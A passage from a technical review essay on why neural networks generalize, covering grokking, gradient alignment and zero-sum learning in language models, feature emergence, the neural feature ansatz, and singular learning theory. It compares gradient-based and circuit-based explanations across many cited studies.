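| 7.0 | 0.0012 | 1.15 | 100% |
| 20 | 0.0001 | 0.09 | 100% |

The factor 1 − 2e^(−0.1t) passes through zero at time 6.93, and every score changes sign at almost the same moment, although nothing special happens to the model between times 6.9 and 7.0. The crossings differ only because of the fast term, which has nearly vanished by then, so they are spread over about 0.005 units of time. With κ_s = 0.05, the jump comes at 13.9 and takes about 0.00001 units. Amir proves that the jump keeps getting sharper without limit as the delay grows.

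A sudden rise in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of a sudden change inside a network. Nanda and colleagues reached the same conclusion from their measurements.

Chatterjee and Zielinski predict that the generalization gap can't shrink during training if the steps are small enough, but in this example it shrinks from about 3 to less than 0.1. The example isn't a strict counterexample, because the test inputs don't come from the same distribution as the training data. The addition network is closer to one, since Nanda and colleagues used full-batch training and held out pairs from the same table. But they also used strong weight decay, which can pull two diverging runs back together. The prediction looks doubtful as a general rule, though these cases don't refute it.

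### Gradients and updates during grokking

Xu (2026), in *Gradient-Direction Sensitivity Reveals Linear-Centroid Coupling Hidden by Optimizer Trajectories*, asked whether the directions in which the weights move reveal where features form. Xu trained two-layer transformers on four operations modulo 97. Xu extracted the three main directions of the optimizer's updates to the attention weights from each stretch of 20 checkpoints, and did the same separately for the raw gradients. Xu then nudged the weights along each direction and compared the change in the network's response to its inputs with the change caused by a nudge in a random direction.

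For networks trained on one operation, the update directions had at most about 9 times the effect of random directions for addition, and 3 to 4 times for the other operations. The gradient directions had 100 to 330 times the effect. Xu points out that much of this difference is nearly automatic, because the gradient and the measured response depend on the same derivatives of the network.

The multitask result is more informative. Xu trained one network on all four operations at once, with shared layers and a separate output for each operation. The network learned all four, but the update directions had only 0.1 to 0.9 times the effect of random ones. When Xu computed the gradient for each operation separately, its main directions had 20 to 45 times the effect of random ones. An update combines four competing gradients with momentum, rescaling and weight decay, which can hide each operation's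 contribution. The comparison changes all of these at once, so it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from the gradients cancelling each other.

Xu also tested whether these directions cause grokking, by restricting the gradients of the attention weights in networks trained on addition. The table shows the step at which test accuracy reached 98 percent, averaged over three runs.

| Gradients for the attention weights | Step |
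|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 3,358 |
| Without the three main directions | 3,300 |
| Without three random directions | 3,358 |
| Only the three main directions | 1,525 |
| Only three random directions | 1,425 |

Removing the main directions made no real difference, and keeping only three directions sped up grokking, regardless of which three. The directions show where features are forming, but the network doesn't need those particular ones. But the rest of the network trained normally and may have done most of the learning. Why the restriction helps is unknown.

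### Which accounts are compatible?

Several of these explanations could be true of the same network. The sines and cosines describe what the network learns. The circuit's efficiency would explain why weight decay favors it, and a changing tangent kernel is an expected outward sign that the circuit is forming. Pope's hypothesis also fits, because when a circuit reuses the same weights for many examples, all of them reinforce it and it needs less weight for each.

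The real disagreements are about what causes the delay, and different experiments would separate the candidates:

| Proposed cause of the delay | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Weight decay slowly favors the efficient circuit | The delay stays the same when the size of the weights can't fall |
| Features change late | The network still generalizes on schedule with its tangent kernel frozen after memorization |
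| A slow direction with fixed features | Freezing the kernel prevents generalization |
| A random search for the general solution | The general circuit grows steadily long before the jump |

Nanda and colleagues have already observed the last of these in their network. For the others, Amir recommends measuring three things separately during training: how much training has acted on a direction, how strongly that direction affects test outputs, and whether the effect moves those outputs towards the right answers. Different combinations of the three can produce similar accuracy curves. The training loss and the tangent kernel between training examples are not enough on their own, because the same training run can generalize to one set of test inputs and fail on another.

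Amir's theorem shows that a delay doesn't *require* features to change. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) supports this with experiments showing grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which have no circuits to form. But neither result shows that a transformer groks in the same way. Amir chose the test scores so that the slow direction would control their sign, and notes that ordinary training need not produce this. The model also differs from real cases, since its test loss falls throughout and its features stay fixed. Power and colleagues saw held-out loss rise for most of the delay, and the addition network's embedding changed until a handful of frequencies dominated it.

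Varma and colleagues' simulation has the same limitation. They put the two competing circuits in by hand, so the simulation shows that these ingredients are enough for grokking, but not that a transformer contains them. Their account's predictions about dataset size held in trained transformers, which is stronger evidence for it.

### How typical is grokking?

A long delay between memorization and generalization seems to need special conditions. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the dataset was barely large enough for the network to generalize, and Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data the gap between training and test loss disappeared. In most of the architectures that Kaarel and Dmitry discuss, test performance rose quickly before training accuracy had passed 50 percent. Some researchers call any such rapid rise grokking, which makes delayed generalization, the original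 meaning of the term, sound more common than it is.

The tasks are unusual too. A modular addition table has one exact rule, and a single circuit can solve all of it. Varma and colleagues think the transition is sharp only when no circuits fall between the memorizing and the general ones. A language model needs many circuits, for tasks such as spelling, grammar and arithmetic, and these probably differ widely in how quickly they form and how efficient they are. Even if each one appeared abruptly, the total loss could fall smoothly.

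Solutions that fit the training data probably compete outside grokking too, and a general mechanism may also develop there before test accuracy improves. The long delay between memorization and generalization is less likely to carry over. Grokking is useful for testing theories of generalization because researchers can see both solutions in the same network, but explaining the delay does not by itself explain why an image classifier generalizes while it is still fitting its training set.

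## Can training gradients explain which features and circuits form?

A language model trains on most of its pretraining text about once, so each batch is nearly new and the generalization gap stays small. An explanation of generalization must therefore account for why training on one text improves predictions on another. This improvement requires the two texts' gradients to align to some extent.

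We can't tell from a low loss what a model has learned. *Position*, a 2024 paper on the theory of language models, argues that two models can have practically the same test loss and still behave very differently. To explain how a model behaves on new text, we also need to know why training produced its particular features and circuits.

### Shared gradients and zero-sum learning

Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose in *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition* that language models generalize by discovering and superposing (adding together) gradients that many examples share. A solution from a shared gradient works for many examples from the start, so it inherently generalizes. They treat the emergence of circuits as one case of this process and find that their hypothesis can explain it.

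For example, copying helps predict both a novel that repeats a surname and a program that repeats a variable name, so both can push the weights towards the same circuit, an induction head. This is close to gradient coherence and to Pope's idea that general circuits receive more reinforcement. How training first finds the circuit seems harder to explain. As in Kaarel and Dmitry's point about grokking, the gradients of the novel and the program may have little in common until part of the circuit exists.

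Earlier work by some of the same researchers suggests how scarce agreement is. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, trained six language models with 14 to 472 million parameters. In each one the loss fell quickly at first and then slowed abruptly, after about 5,000 steps. From then on, the loss at step T was close to

L_d · (t_d / T)^r

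where t_d is the step at which the slowdown came, L_d is the loss at that step, and r is the rate of improvement afterwards. In the smallest model r was 0.013, so doubling the number of steps reduced the loss by only 0.9 percent. In the largest it was 0.035, which gives 2.4 percent.

They attribute the slowdown to zero-sum learning, in which better predictions of some tokens come at the cost of worse predictions of others. If Δᵢ is the change in the loss on token i over some stretch of training, their measure of cancellation is

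D = 1 − |Δ₁ + … + Δₙ| / (|Δ₁| + … + |Δₙ|)

Suppose the loss on one token falls by 0.3 and the loss on another rises by 0.2. The net change is 0.1 out of a total movement of 0.5, so D is 0.8. The overall improvement equals the average size of the changes times 1 − D. During the slowdown, the average size fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which alone would have made progress 1.5 times slower. D rose from 0.5 to 0.95, which alone would have made progress ten times slower, so cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown.

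Mircea and colleagues trace this cancellation to the gradients. They computed the same ratio for token gradients, one parameter at a time and with an approximation that avoids computing every gradient. The ratio was high from the start and peaked as the loss began to fall more slowly. The loss surface became flatter during this slowdown, which counts against another explanation they considered, that steps were overshooting the minima of some examples.

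They describe the gradients as systematically opposed, which is stronger than the measure supports, because unrelated gradients also cancel. If the losses on 10,000 tokens each moved up or down by the same amount at random, D would be about 0.99. Like the low values of α on ImageNet, the result is consistent with a network in which most gradients have little to do with each other. *Gradient Dissent in Language Model Training and Saturation*, a forerunner of this work, gives better evidence of real opposition. It splits the gradient into a part that raises the score of the right token and a part that lowers the scores of the wrong ones, and finds that improving the loss along one eventually worsens it along the other.

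Larger models had more cancellation in the average parameter, but also more parameters with little cancellation. That leaves more directions in which gradients from different tokens can align, which may be why the larger models' loss kept falling faster after the slowdown. This explains only part of the benefit of size, because the model with 37 million parameters already had a loss 0.76 lower than the one with 14 million at step 32, mainly because its gradients were longer. By step 8,192, the gap was only 0.45.

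### Where the signal for a feature comes from

These measurements show whether the gradients from different tokens point in similar directions, but not what the model learns from them. To explain a particular feature, we have to find out which prediction errors pushed the weights towards it. Features that don't help predict the next token are especially puzzling, because pretraining optimizes only next-token prediction.

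*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) divides the training gradient into three parts, according to how it reaches the weights that compute a feature at a given position. For example, a feature could mark a plural subject in the text "The teachers near the desk are tired. The students are late."

- **Direct learning:** At "students", the feature helps the model predict the next word, "are". The gradient of that prediction error runs back through the activations at "students".
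- **Pre-caching:** At "teachers", the next word is "near", and the feature is no help. But when the model reaches "desk", an attention head can look the feature up at "teachers" and use it to predict "are". The gradient of this later error runs back through attention to "teachers".
- **Circuit sharing:** A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If training builds the feature because it helps at "students", the same weights will tend to compute it at "teachers" as well, even if no gradient passes through the activations there.

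The three parts add up to the whole gradient. To separate them, Rofin and colleagues block the gradient at the chosen activations. The gradient that still reaches the weights is the shared part. Of the gradient that no longer reaches them, the portion from the next token's error is the direct part, and the portion from later tokens' errors is the pre-cached part.

They then estimate how much each part of the gradient contributed to a feature over the whole of training. Let a be the feature's strength on some input in the current model and a* its strength in the finished one. The mismatch is ½(a − a*)². A part's influence is the rate at which a small step using only that part reduces the mismatch, summed over all training steps. This requires training the model twice with the same random seed and data order, because the finished feature must be known before the second run.

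Experiments on two toy tasks confirmed that the parts of the gradient have different effects. In one task, each sequence started with random tokens and continued with whichever tokens had been most frequent so far. A running count doesn't help predict the random tokens, but networks represented it during that part anyway. They represented it much less reliably when the researchers both blocked pre-caching and prevented sharing by giving early and late positions separate weights. The other task needed a two-layer circuit similar to an induction head. Networks without pre-caching never learned it, because the first layer's output is useful only to later positions.

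The method also helps with a dispute about OthelloGPT, a transformer that learns to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from lists of moves. Researchers had found the state of the board in its activations, but later work found this "world model" fragile. Rofin and colleagues separated the squares that affect which moves are legal next from those that don't. The table gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the total influence of each group.

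| Part of the gradient | Squares that affect the next move | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

The irrelevant squares get no clear direct signal, and the model represents them less accurately. It still represents them, mostly because of circuit sharing, with some help from pre-caching. This is the same kind of transfer that gradient coherence describes, except that it happens between positions in a sequence. An update that helps at one position also changes what the network computes at another.

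The results for language were more mixed. On simple children's stories, small models reached a loss of 2.53 with pre-caching and 3.29 without it. But features for parts of speech and grammatical relations came mainly from direct learning, and probes could read them about equally well from models with and without pre-caching. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks how far into a story a token is, and its influence began only partway through training.

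Retraining a large model this way would take too much compute, so for Gemma 2 2B, Rofin and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time from the finished model and divided the effect on later predictions by the effect on the next-token prediction. This approximates the ratio of pre-cached to direct influence, but only near the end of training. Features with very high or very low ratios were more often about code and other formal text. Features with high ratios contributed less to predicting tokens several steps ahead, so pre-caching is not the same as planning.

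Once we know a feature, the decomposition shows which errors pushed towards it. It doesn't compare texts with each other, so we can't use it to determine whether a thousand texts supported the feature or only ten.

### The neural feature ansatz

Another approach looks for a formula that links the trained weights to what the network responds to. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer) concerns a layer with weight matrix W. It states that

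WᵀW ∝ [average over examples of ∇f ∇fᵀ]ˢ

Here f is the network's output, ∇f is its gradient with respect to the layer's input, and s is a positive power. As with saliency maps, the weights stay fixed while the input varies, so these are not training gradients. Under the ansatz, the input directions that the layer amplifies (the left side) are those that affect the output most, on average (the right side).

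The two sides of the formula often match closely. *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports correlations above 0.97 between them in the first layer, on four classification tasks with photographs of faces. Models that aren't neural networks can also learn features using the formula. An example is a kernel method, which predicts from the similarity between inputs. After the kernel method is fitted, the right side of the formula is computed and used to reweight the inputs, and the process is repeated. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) uses this procedure to produce grokking on modular arithmetic. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) reports an average accuracy on 120 tabular datasets of 85.10 percent with the reweighting and 83.71 percent without it.

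For deep linear networks, the ansatz follows from the way training balances the layers. Take two layers, f = W₂W₁x, with W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ. The gradient is the same for every input, and the average on the right side is

W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

so the ansatz holds with s = ½. Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, proved that with L layers the power is 1/L. Training with very small steps preserves the balance if the network starts with it, and weight decay creates it if the network doesn't.

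The proof doesn't extend to nonlinear networks in general. Tansley and colleagues give the example of a function that replaces negative values of two inputs with zero and adds the results. A network with two ReLU neurons, one for each input, computes it exactly. The first layer treats all directions equally, so WᵀW is the identity matrix. But both inputs affect the output whenever both are positive, which makes the averaged gradient matrix three times as strong along (1, 1) as along (1, −1). No positive power of that matrix is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. If we add a third neuron that takes both inputs but has no effect on the output, the ansatz holds perfectly, so whether it holds can depend on weights that don't affect what the network computes.

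Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed a more extreme failure case. The target was 0.02·x₁x₂ + x₃x₄, and nearly all training examples were the single input (1, 1, 0, 0). At that input, only x₁ and x₂ affect the output, so they dominate the averaged gradients. The network still has to learn the much stronger second term from the few remaining examples, and it puts most of its weight on that term. The similarity between the averaged gradients and the weights was below 0.068, where 1 is a perfect match.

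Their alternative starts from the training gradient. Training with weight decay of strength λ comes to rest when the pull of the data and the pull towards zero cancel, so

W = −(1/λ) · (average per-example gradient with respect to W)

Multiplying both sides by Wᵀ gives a replacement for the ansatz, and this replacement reached a similarity of 0.994 in the same example. It also ties features to training gradients more directly than anything else in this literature. A direction remains in the weights only if the examples' gradients, on average, still reinforce it, much as Chatterjee and Zielinski would expect.

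But neither formula explains why a network generalizes. The second holds wherever training converges, whether the network has found a rule or memorized its data, and it matches the weights poorly until late in training. The ansatz also fails to distinguish rules from memorization. In a one-layer linear model, the gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector, so the ansatz holds automatically. In the six-feature example, both the weights (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8) and the memorizing weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) satisfy it. Tansley and colleagues also find no obvious connection between the ansatz and generalization.

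### The order in which features appear

If shared gradients build features, the features that help with the most text should tend to form first. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tracks features through 32 snapshots of Pythia models with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. It uses a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on all the snapshots together. Each feature has one strength per token, shared across snapshots, but a separate direction vector in each snapshot. The length of that vector shows how far the feature has developed.

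Some features existed at initialization and later faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most of these lasted. In the larger model, features that respond to the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features and features that depend on wider context mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 features. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was only 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

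This order fits a gradient account, but perhaps too easily, because there are several possible explanations. The previous token is useful almost everywhere, so the gradients of many texts should push towards features for it. An induction head needs the output of a previous-token head, so the gradient towards an induction head should be weak until a previous-token head exists. Previous-token features are also simpler than induction heads. To tell these explanations apart, we would have to measure how well the gradients of different texts agree on a feature before it forms.

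Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, describe one way a circuit with several parts can begin to form. They studied a neuron that responds to German text, and neurons in later layers that continue common German phrases only when the German neuron is active. Both parts formed early because each was useful by itself, and they began to work together only afterwards. Each part could receive a useful gradient before the other had formed, which may be why language models rarely show the long delays of grokking. But many other context neurons formed early and then disappeared, and an account of why features form doesn't explain why training later removes them.

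Training can also go through a broad sequence of phases without any particular circuit. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues found three phases in Pythia and OLMo models. After a short warm-up, the models' representations spread over more dimensions, while their predictions came to match the frequencies of short token sequences. The representations then concentrated in fewer directions, and the models got much better at answering factual questions. A small linear model trained by gradient descent went through similar phases, provided that some tokens were much more common than others and there were fewer dimensions than tokens.

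When a model represents more features than it has dimensions, it is harder to predict when a given feature will form. The features overlap, so a training step that improves one can disturb another. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) points out that the standard theory, in which training fits the strongest patterns in the data first, typically assumes a direct match between the model's dimensions and the features in the data.

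The training schedule, as well as the text, may contribute to the turning point near step 1,000. In Li and colleagues' models, the first phase coincided with the initial increase in the learning rate. Quirke and colleagues saw many tasks change at once during the same period.

### What an average gradient hides

A language model learns grammar, arithmetic, code and much else from the same updates, which is a problem for finding features. In Xu's small network for four arithmetic operations, the direction of the combined updates didn't help find features, but the direction of each operation's own gradient did.

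Something similar happened in a network that learned only addition. Xu took the gradients of 512 examples and found the three directions in which they differed most. Halfway through training, nudging the weights along these directions changed the network's response to its inputs about 92 times as much as a random nudge did, compared with 63 times for a nudge along the average gradient. The strongest of the three directions was almost perpendicular to the average gradient. By the end of training, the average gradient had the larger effect. As in Xu's other comparisons, part of any such effect is automatic.

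α compares the average gradient with the total and treats everything else as disagreement. But some of that disagreement may come from groups of examples that each support a different circuit. A language model could then have a very low α even if the gradients within each group agree strongly.

*Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) splits the gradients of individual training documents into sparse components, roughly as a sparse autoencoder does with activations. It takes this approach because fine-tuning often teaches concepts that many documents share. Researchers don't have to choose a behavior to study beforehand. If the components matched features found in activations, they would connect gradient-based explanations with those based on features and circuits. The obstacle is the size of the gradients. Xu estimates that storing them for 512 examples takes about two terabytes for a model with a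 billion parameters.

### Large gradients and important components

It is tempting to assume that the parts of a network with the largest gradients are the ones that matter most. Whether this makes sense depends on the gradient:

| Gradient of | With respect to | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, during training | Weights | How an update will change the network |
| Loss, after training | Weights | How sensitive the finished network is to changes in its weights |
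| A behavior, after training | Activations | Roughly how much a component contributes |
| Output, after training | A layer's input | Which inputs the network responds to |

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) tested the second of these. Ye trained four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on longer lists. Ye ranked the 20 attention heads and MLP blocks by the size of their weight gradients, and again by how much accuracy fell when each was removed. The correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.72 for reversing but only 0.27 for sorting, and was −0.18 in one sorting run. In the sorting networks, heads in the second layer tended to rank higher by gradient than by accuracy loss, while heads in the last layer tended to rank lower.

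Redundancy explains part of the mismatch. Removing one of the overrated heads from a sorting network lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8, so they could evidently stand in for each other. Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times greater than the individual results predict, but that compares removing several heads with removing one. There were about 3.5 overrated heads per run, so if the joint test removed them all, the separate losses would add up to about 11 points. The joint loss would then be about four times the predicted loss, which is still a large discrepancy.

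This is a reason for caution when pruning a network by gradient size. It applies less directly to the standard shortcut for finding circuits, which uses gradients with respect to activations. Redundancy could also make that method's results misleading, as it does in experiments that remove one component at a time.

Training gradients may still have built the important heads. A head can receive large gradients early in training and have a small gradient by the end, once it has learned its role, just as examples that the network has fitted have almost none. Ye measured gradients only in finished networks. A proper test would add up each component's updates over the whole training run, as Rofin and colleagues did for features, and then remove components individually and in groups to see which ones the network needs on new inputs.

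## Do gradient explanations and circuit explanations conflict?

Gradient and circuit explanations mostly address different questions. Gradient explanations describe how training changes a network, and circuit explanations describe how the trained network produces its outputs. They can still conflict, because researchers have offered each as the explanation of why networks generalize.

| | Gradient explanations | Circuit explanations |
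|---|---|---|
| What they explain | Why the same training procedure generalizes on some data and memorizes other data | How a trained network reaches its answers, and so where it is likely to fail |
| What they measure | Agreement between per-example gradients during training | Changes in the output when researchers alter activations |
| What they can predict before testing | How much a training step should help on new data from the same source | Whether an answer to an unfamiliar kind of input is likely to be right |
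| What intervention they support | Changing how the optimizer combines gradients | Removing or editing features |
| Largest scale so far | Image networks on ImageNet, and fine-tuning of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters | Removing induction heads from models with 70 billion parameters, though most detailed circuits come from much smaller ones |

The predictions in the third row have limits. Litman and Guo base their update rule on a one-step estimate, but they also prove that, with squared loss, the change in the test outputs is a linear function of the change in the training outputs, even if the tangent kernel changes. In one experiment, the kernel's change peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's original size, and the predicted and actual output changes still had a correlation of 0.991. But computing that function requires the network's gradients on the test inputs throughout training,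 and anyone who has those inputs can run the network on them instead.

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* instead predicts whether a language model's answers to unfamiliar prompts are right. Its method only works where researchers have already found the mechanism that usually produces the answers. In one task, for example, the model is asked whether a price lies between two bounds, and researchers already knew which activations carry the key steps of the calculation. To judge the model's answer to an unfamiliar prompt, such as one with lira signs rather than dollar signs, the method copies those activations from the unfamiliar prompt into runs on familiar ones. If the model then gives the same answer as it gave to the lira prompt, the usual mechanism probably produced that answer, and the answer is more likely to be right. On unfamiliar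 inputs across five tasks, this method improved the average score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 13.84 percent over earlier methods.

### Can the finished network explain generalization?

Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that the nature of the final solution can't be the ultimate explanation of generalization. Stopping early typically shrinks the generalization gap, and there is no gap on average before the first step, so a small gap can't depend on something that training reaches only at the end. This is one of their objections to flatness as an explanation. A theory about updates explains the small gap at both the start and the end of training, while a theory of flat minima explains only the end by flatness and has to explain the start by the fact that random weights don't depend on the data.

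The argument works against theories that apply only when training converges, such as the maximum-margin result, but not obviously against circuit explanations, because researchers can study circuits at any point in training. Nanda and colleagues followed the modular addition circuit through thousands of epochs in which test loss was still high.

The argument is also only about the gap between training and test loss. Chatterjee and Zielinski stress that they are not trying to explain test loss itself. But an untrained network has no gap only because it does equally badly on training and test data. We also want to know why a trained network does well on new data, and a circuit can help explain that.

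Their six-feature example shows the difference. The table gives the losses on the real set if we stop training once it has removed a given share of the error in the model's outputs.

| Error removed | Training loss | Held-out loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.405 | 0.423 | 0.018 |
| 50% | 0.125 | 0.18 | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The untrained model has the smallest gap and the worst held-out loss. Stopping halfway leaves a larger gap than finishing does, so early stopping doesn't always shrink the gap. The gap falls in the second half of training however small the steps are, which also counts against Chatterjee and Zielinski's prediction that the gap can't fall. There is only one held-out example, but any new example with the shared feature and an unseen private one would give the same numbers. To explain why the finished model does best on new data,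 we have to mention its weight of 0.8 on the shared feature, which is a fact about the solution.

Part of their argument still holds. The final weights determine the loss on any data set, so they are enough to calculate the generalization gap for a single run. But we can't tell from them whether another training set of the same kind would have produced a similar network, which is what stability concerns.

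### Physics, biology and evolution

Simon and colleagues treat the two kinds of explanation as different levels of one science. They call the theory of training they hope for "learning mechanics" and compare it to physics. In this comparison, interpretability is the biology of neural networks, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals is their psychology. In their view, interpretability is still largely qualitative because functions that mean something to people, such as telling dogs from cats by their pixels, are hard to put into mathematics. Learning mechanics would be quantitative, but too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

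They expect each field to help the other. Interpretability researchers often assume that features are directions in activation space, that circuits sit in particular parts of a network, that few of them matter for any one input, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold. Interpretability gives theorists specific things to explain, such as induction heads and the sines and cosines in networks that do modular arithmetic.

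The analogy with physics is a little off, because physics and biology can describe the same animal at the same moment, whereas a theory of training describes how a network came to be the way it is. Simon and colleagues also compare learning mechanics to evolution, which seems closer. Naomi Saphra had made a similar case in The Gradient's *Interpretability Creationism*, arguing that it is hard to tell "a pleasing story from a useful analysis" if we ignore how a network developed. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, she warned that structures in language models that look important may be vestigial, meaning the model no longer uses them. An ablation can show that such a structure does nothing now, but explaining why it is there requires the history of training.

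### How much could a theory of training explain?

This division of labor assumes that a theory of training will help explain circuits. Lawrence Chan doubted this in *Quick Paper Review*, a response to Simon and colleagues, where he saw "no hope to understand the algorithms learned by any particular network". He thought they had argued more convincingly that a theory would exist than that it would be useful. The main practical success he saw was a set of rules for choosing settings, such as the learning rate, on a small network and reusing them on a large one.

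One commenter replied that if sophisticated theory has so much trouble with the leading language models, what's missing is probably a theory of data. Chan answered that generalization must also reflect how a network learns, since no amount of data would make a rock generalize. He added that toy models of how features overlap had arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because they led to sparse autoencoders.

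A few days later he partly retracted the review, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had credited the rules for transferring settings to one brilliant person, Greg Yang. When he reread the literature, he found that Yang had built on earlier studies of how signals pass through very wide networks, and on a way of taking the infinite-width limit in which features still change. So at least one tradition in the field had made cumulative progress and produced predictions that held up in practice.

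After the retraction, Chan still says that a theory of why SGD generalizes and which features a network learns is "far from established", and he doesn't think the work on wide networks addresses the puzzles that Zhang and colleagues and Nagarajan and Kolter raised. That seems right. Even Rofin and colleagues' method, which traces the training signal behind a feature, works only after somebody has found the feature.

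### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for Bayesian statistics, is a third position. It explains generalization by how much of parameter space a solution takes up. Many settings of the weights can compute the same function, and simpler functions tend to have more such settings.

We can measure this by the volume of the region around a solution where the loss is within ε of the solution's loss. As ε shrinks, that volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient, so a smaller λ means a larger region. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region is a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. For a loss of w₁², the second weight has no effect, so the region is a strip of width 2√ε and λ is ½. If both weights lie between −1 and 1 and ε is 0.0001, the strip has an area of 0.04 and the disc only 0.0003. In simple cases like these, λ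 is half the number of weights that affect the loss.

Bayesian learning starts with a probability for every setting of the weights and updates all of them as examples arrive. After n examples, the probability of a region with average training loss L is roughly proportional to

e^(−nL) · n^(−λ)

Suppose two solutions have the same loss, but λ is 10 for one and 12 for the other. After 1,000 examples, the first is about a million times more probable. The first solution should also do better on new data, because the expected error is λ/n, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains. *Patterning* (2026) calls this preference for simpler solutions internal model selection.

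The same formula implies that learning can happen in stages. If a more complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a λ 5 higher than a simpler one, it is less probable at first but becomes more probable after about 4,200 examples. Something similar seems to happen in ordinary training. *Math for AI safety* reports that the estimated λ jumps as new internal structure forms. If that holds up, λ could link training to the appearance of circuits. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the idea to grokking in small networks.

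Unlike ordinary flatness, λ doesn't change when we rescale the weights. In the model that outputs a·b·x, the settings a = b = 1 and a = 10, b = 0.1 have very different sharpness, but λ is ½ for both. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (Muta and Imaizumi, 2026) proves that, at a minimum, the population loss curves in at most 2λ independent directions. It also uses λ to bound how many distinguishable loss functions lie near the best solution, without counting parameters directly. These results don't assume Bayesian learning, but they also don't show that training ends up where λ is small.

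Several commenters on Chan's second post object that SGD is not Bayesian learning. SGD follows a single path and never compares whole regions of parameter space. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) says that the theory has been verified for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its link to the stages of SGD training is a conjecture. One response, in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), is to treat the neighborhood of each point on the training path as a small Bayesian model. This lets researchers use the theory's tools on real networks, but doesn't show that the Bayesian probabilities affect the path training takes.

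Larsson (2026) replies more directly in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* by studying gradient descent with random noise. For example, the loss x₁⁴x₂² is zero whenever either weight is zero. The gradient is zero along the line x₂ = 0, so without noise, weights on that line would not move. But noise keeps moving x₂ slightly away from zero, and the loss is then lower when x₁ is closer to zero. On average this pushes x₁ towards zero with a strength of about 2/x₁, which is 2 when x₁ is 1 and 20 when x₁ is 0.1. The weights should end up on the line x₁ = 0, where λ is ¼ instead of ½, and stay there. The oscillations at the edge of stability push the weights towards flatter regions in much the same way.

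Larsson's analysis assumes equally strong noise in every direction, very small learning rates and a smoothness that rules out ReLU networks, and he doesn't prove that the noisy process converges to the limit he describes. His result also concerns the training loss, while the theory's guarantee about new data concerns the population loss, and he leaves the connection between them open. A network that has memorized random labels also has a training loss near zero, so the same pull would act on it. The pull alone therefore can't explain why some networks with near-zero training loss generalize and others don't.

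Another objection in the same discussion is that the theory shows networks strongly favor some solutions, but not why those solutions suit natural data. A defender of the theory largely agrees, saying it shows how very large models can generalize, but not why they do. They also expect the Bayesian probabilities to govern the statistics of SGD to a significant degree.

They also disagree about sample size. The theory's formulas become accurate as the number of examples grows, but overparameterized networks have few examples for each parameter. One critic suspects that the right function is already favored before the terms with λ matter most. The defender replies that such approximations often work well for moderate samples and that experiments have to settle the question.

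The six-feature example illustrates the second objection. Four examples constrain six weights, so λ is 2 at every solution that fits, including the memorizing one. A Bayesian learner could still prefer (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0.8) if its starting probabilities favored short weight vectors, but λ would not contribute to that preference.

### Where the explanations do disagree

One disagreement is about what an explanation should look like. Chatterjee and Zielinski argue that because networks generalize with many activation functions, losses and kinds of task, a satisfactory explanation can't depend closely on the details of one system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want those details because, for them, a mechanistic explanation traces an unbroken chain of causes through a particular model, which general laws and statistical relationships don't do. They don't count even Varma and colleagues' circuit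 efficiency as an explanation in terms of real parts of the network, because it relies on a hypothesized measure. By that standard, α doesn't qualify either. The dispute is mostly about words, since it doesn't lead to different predictions.

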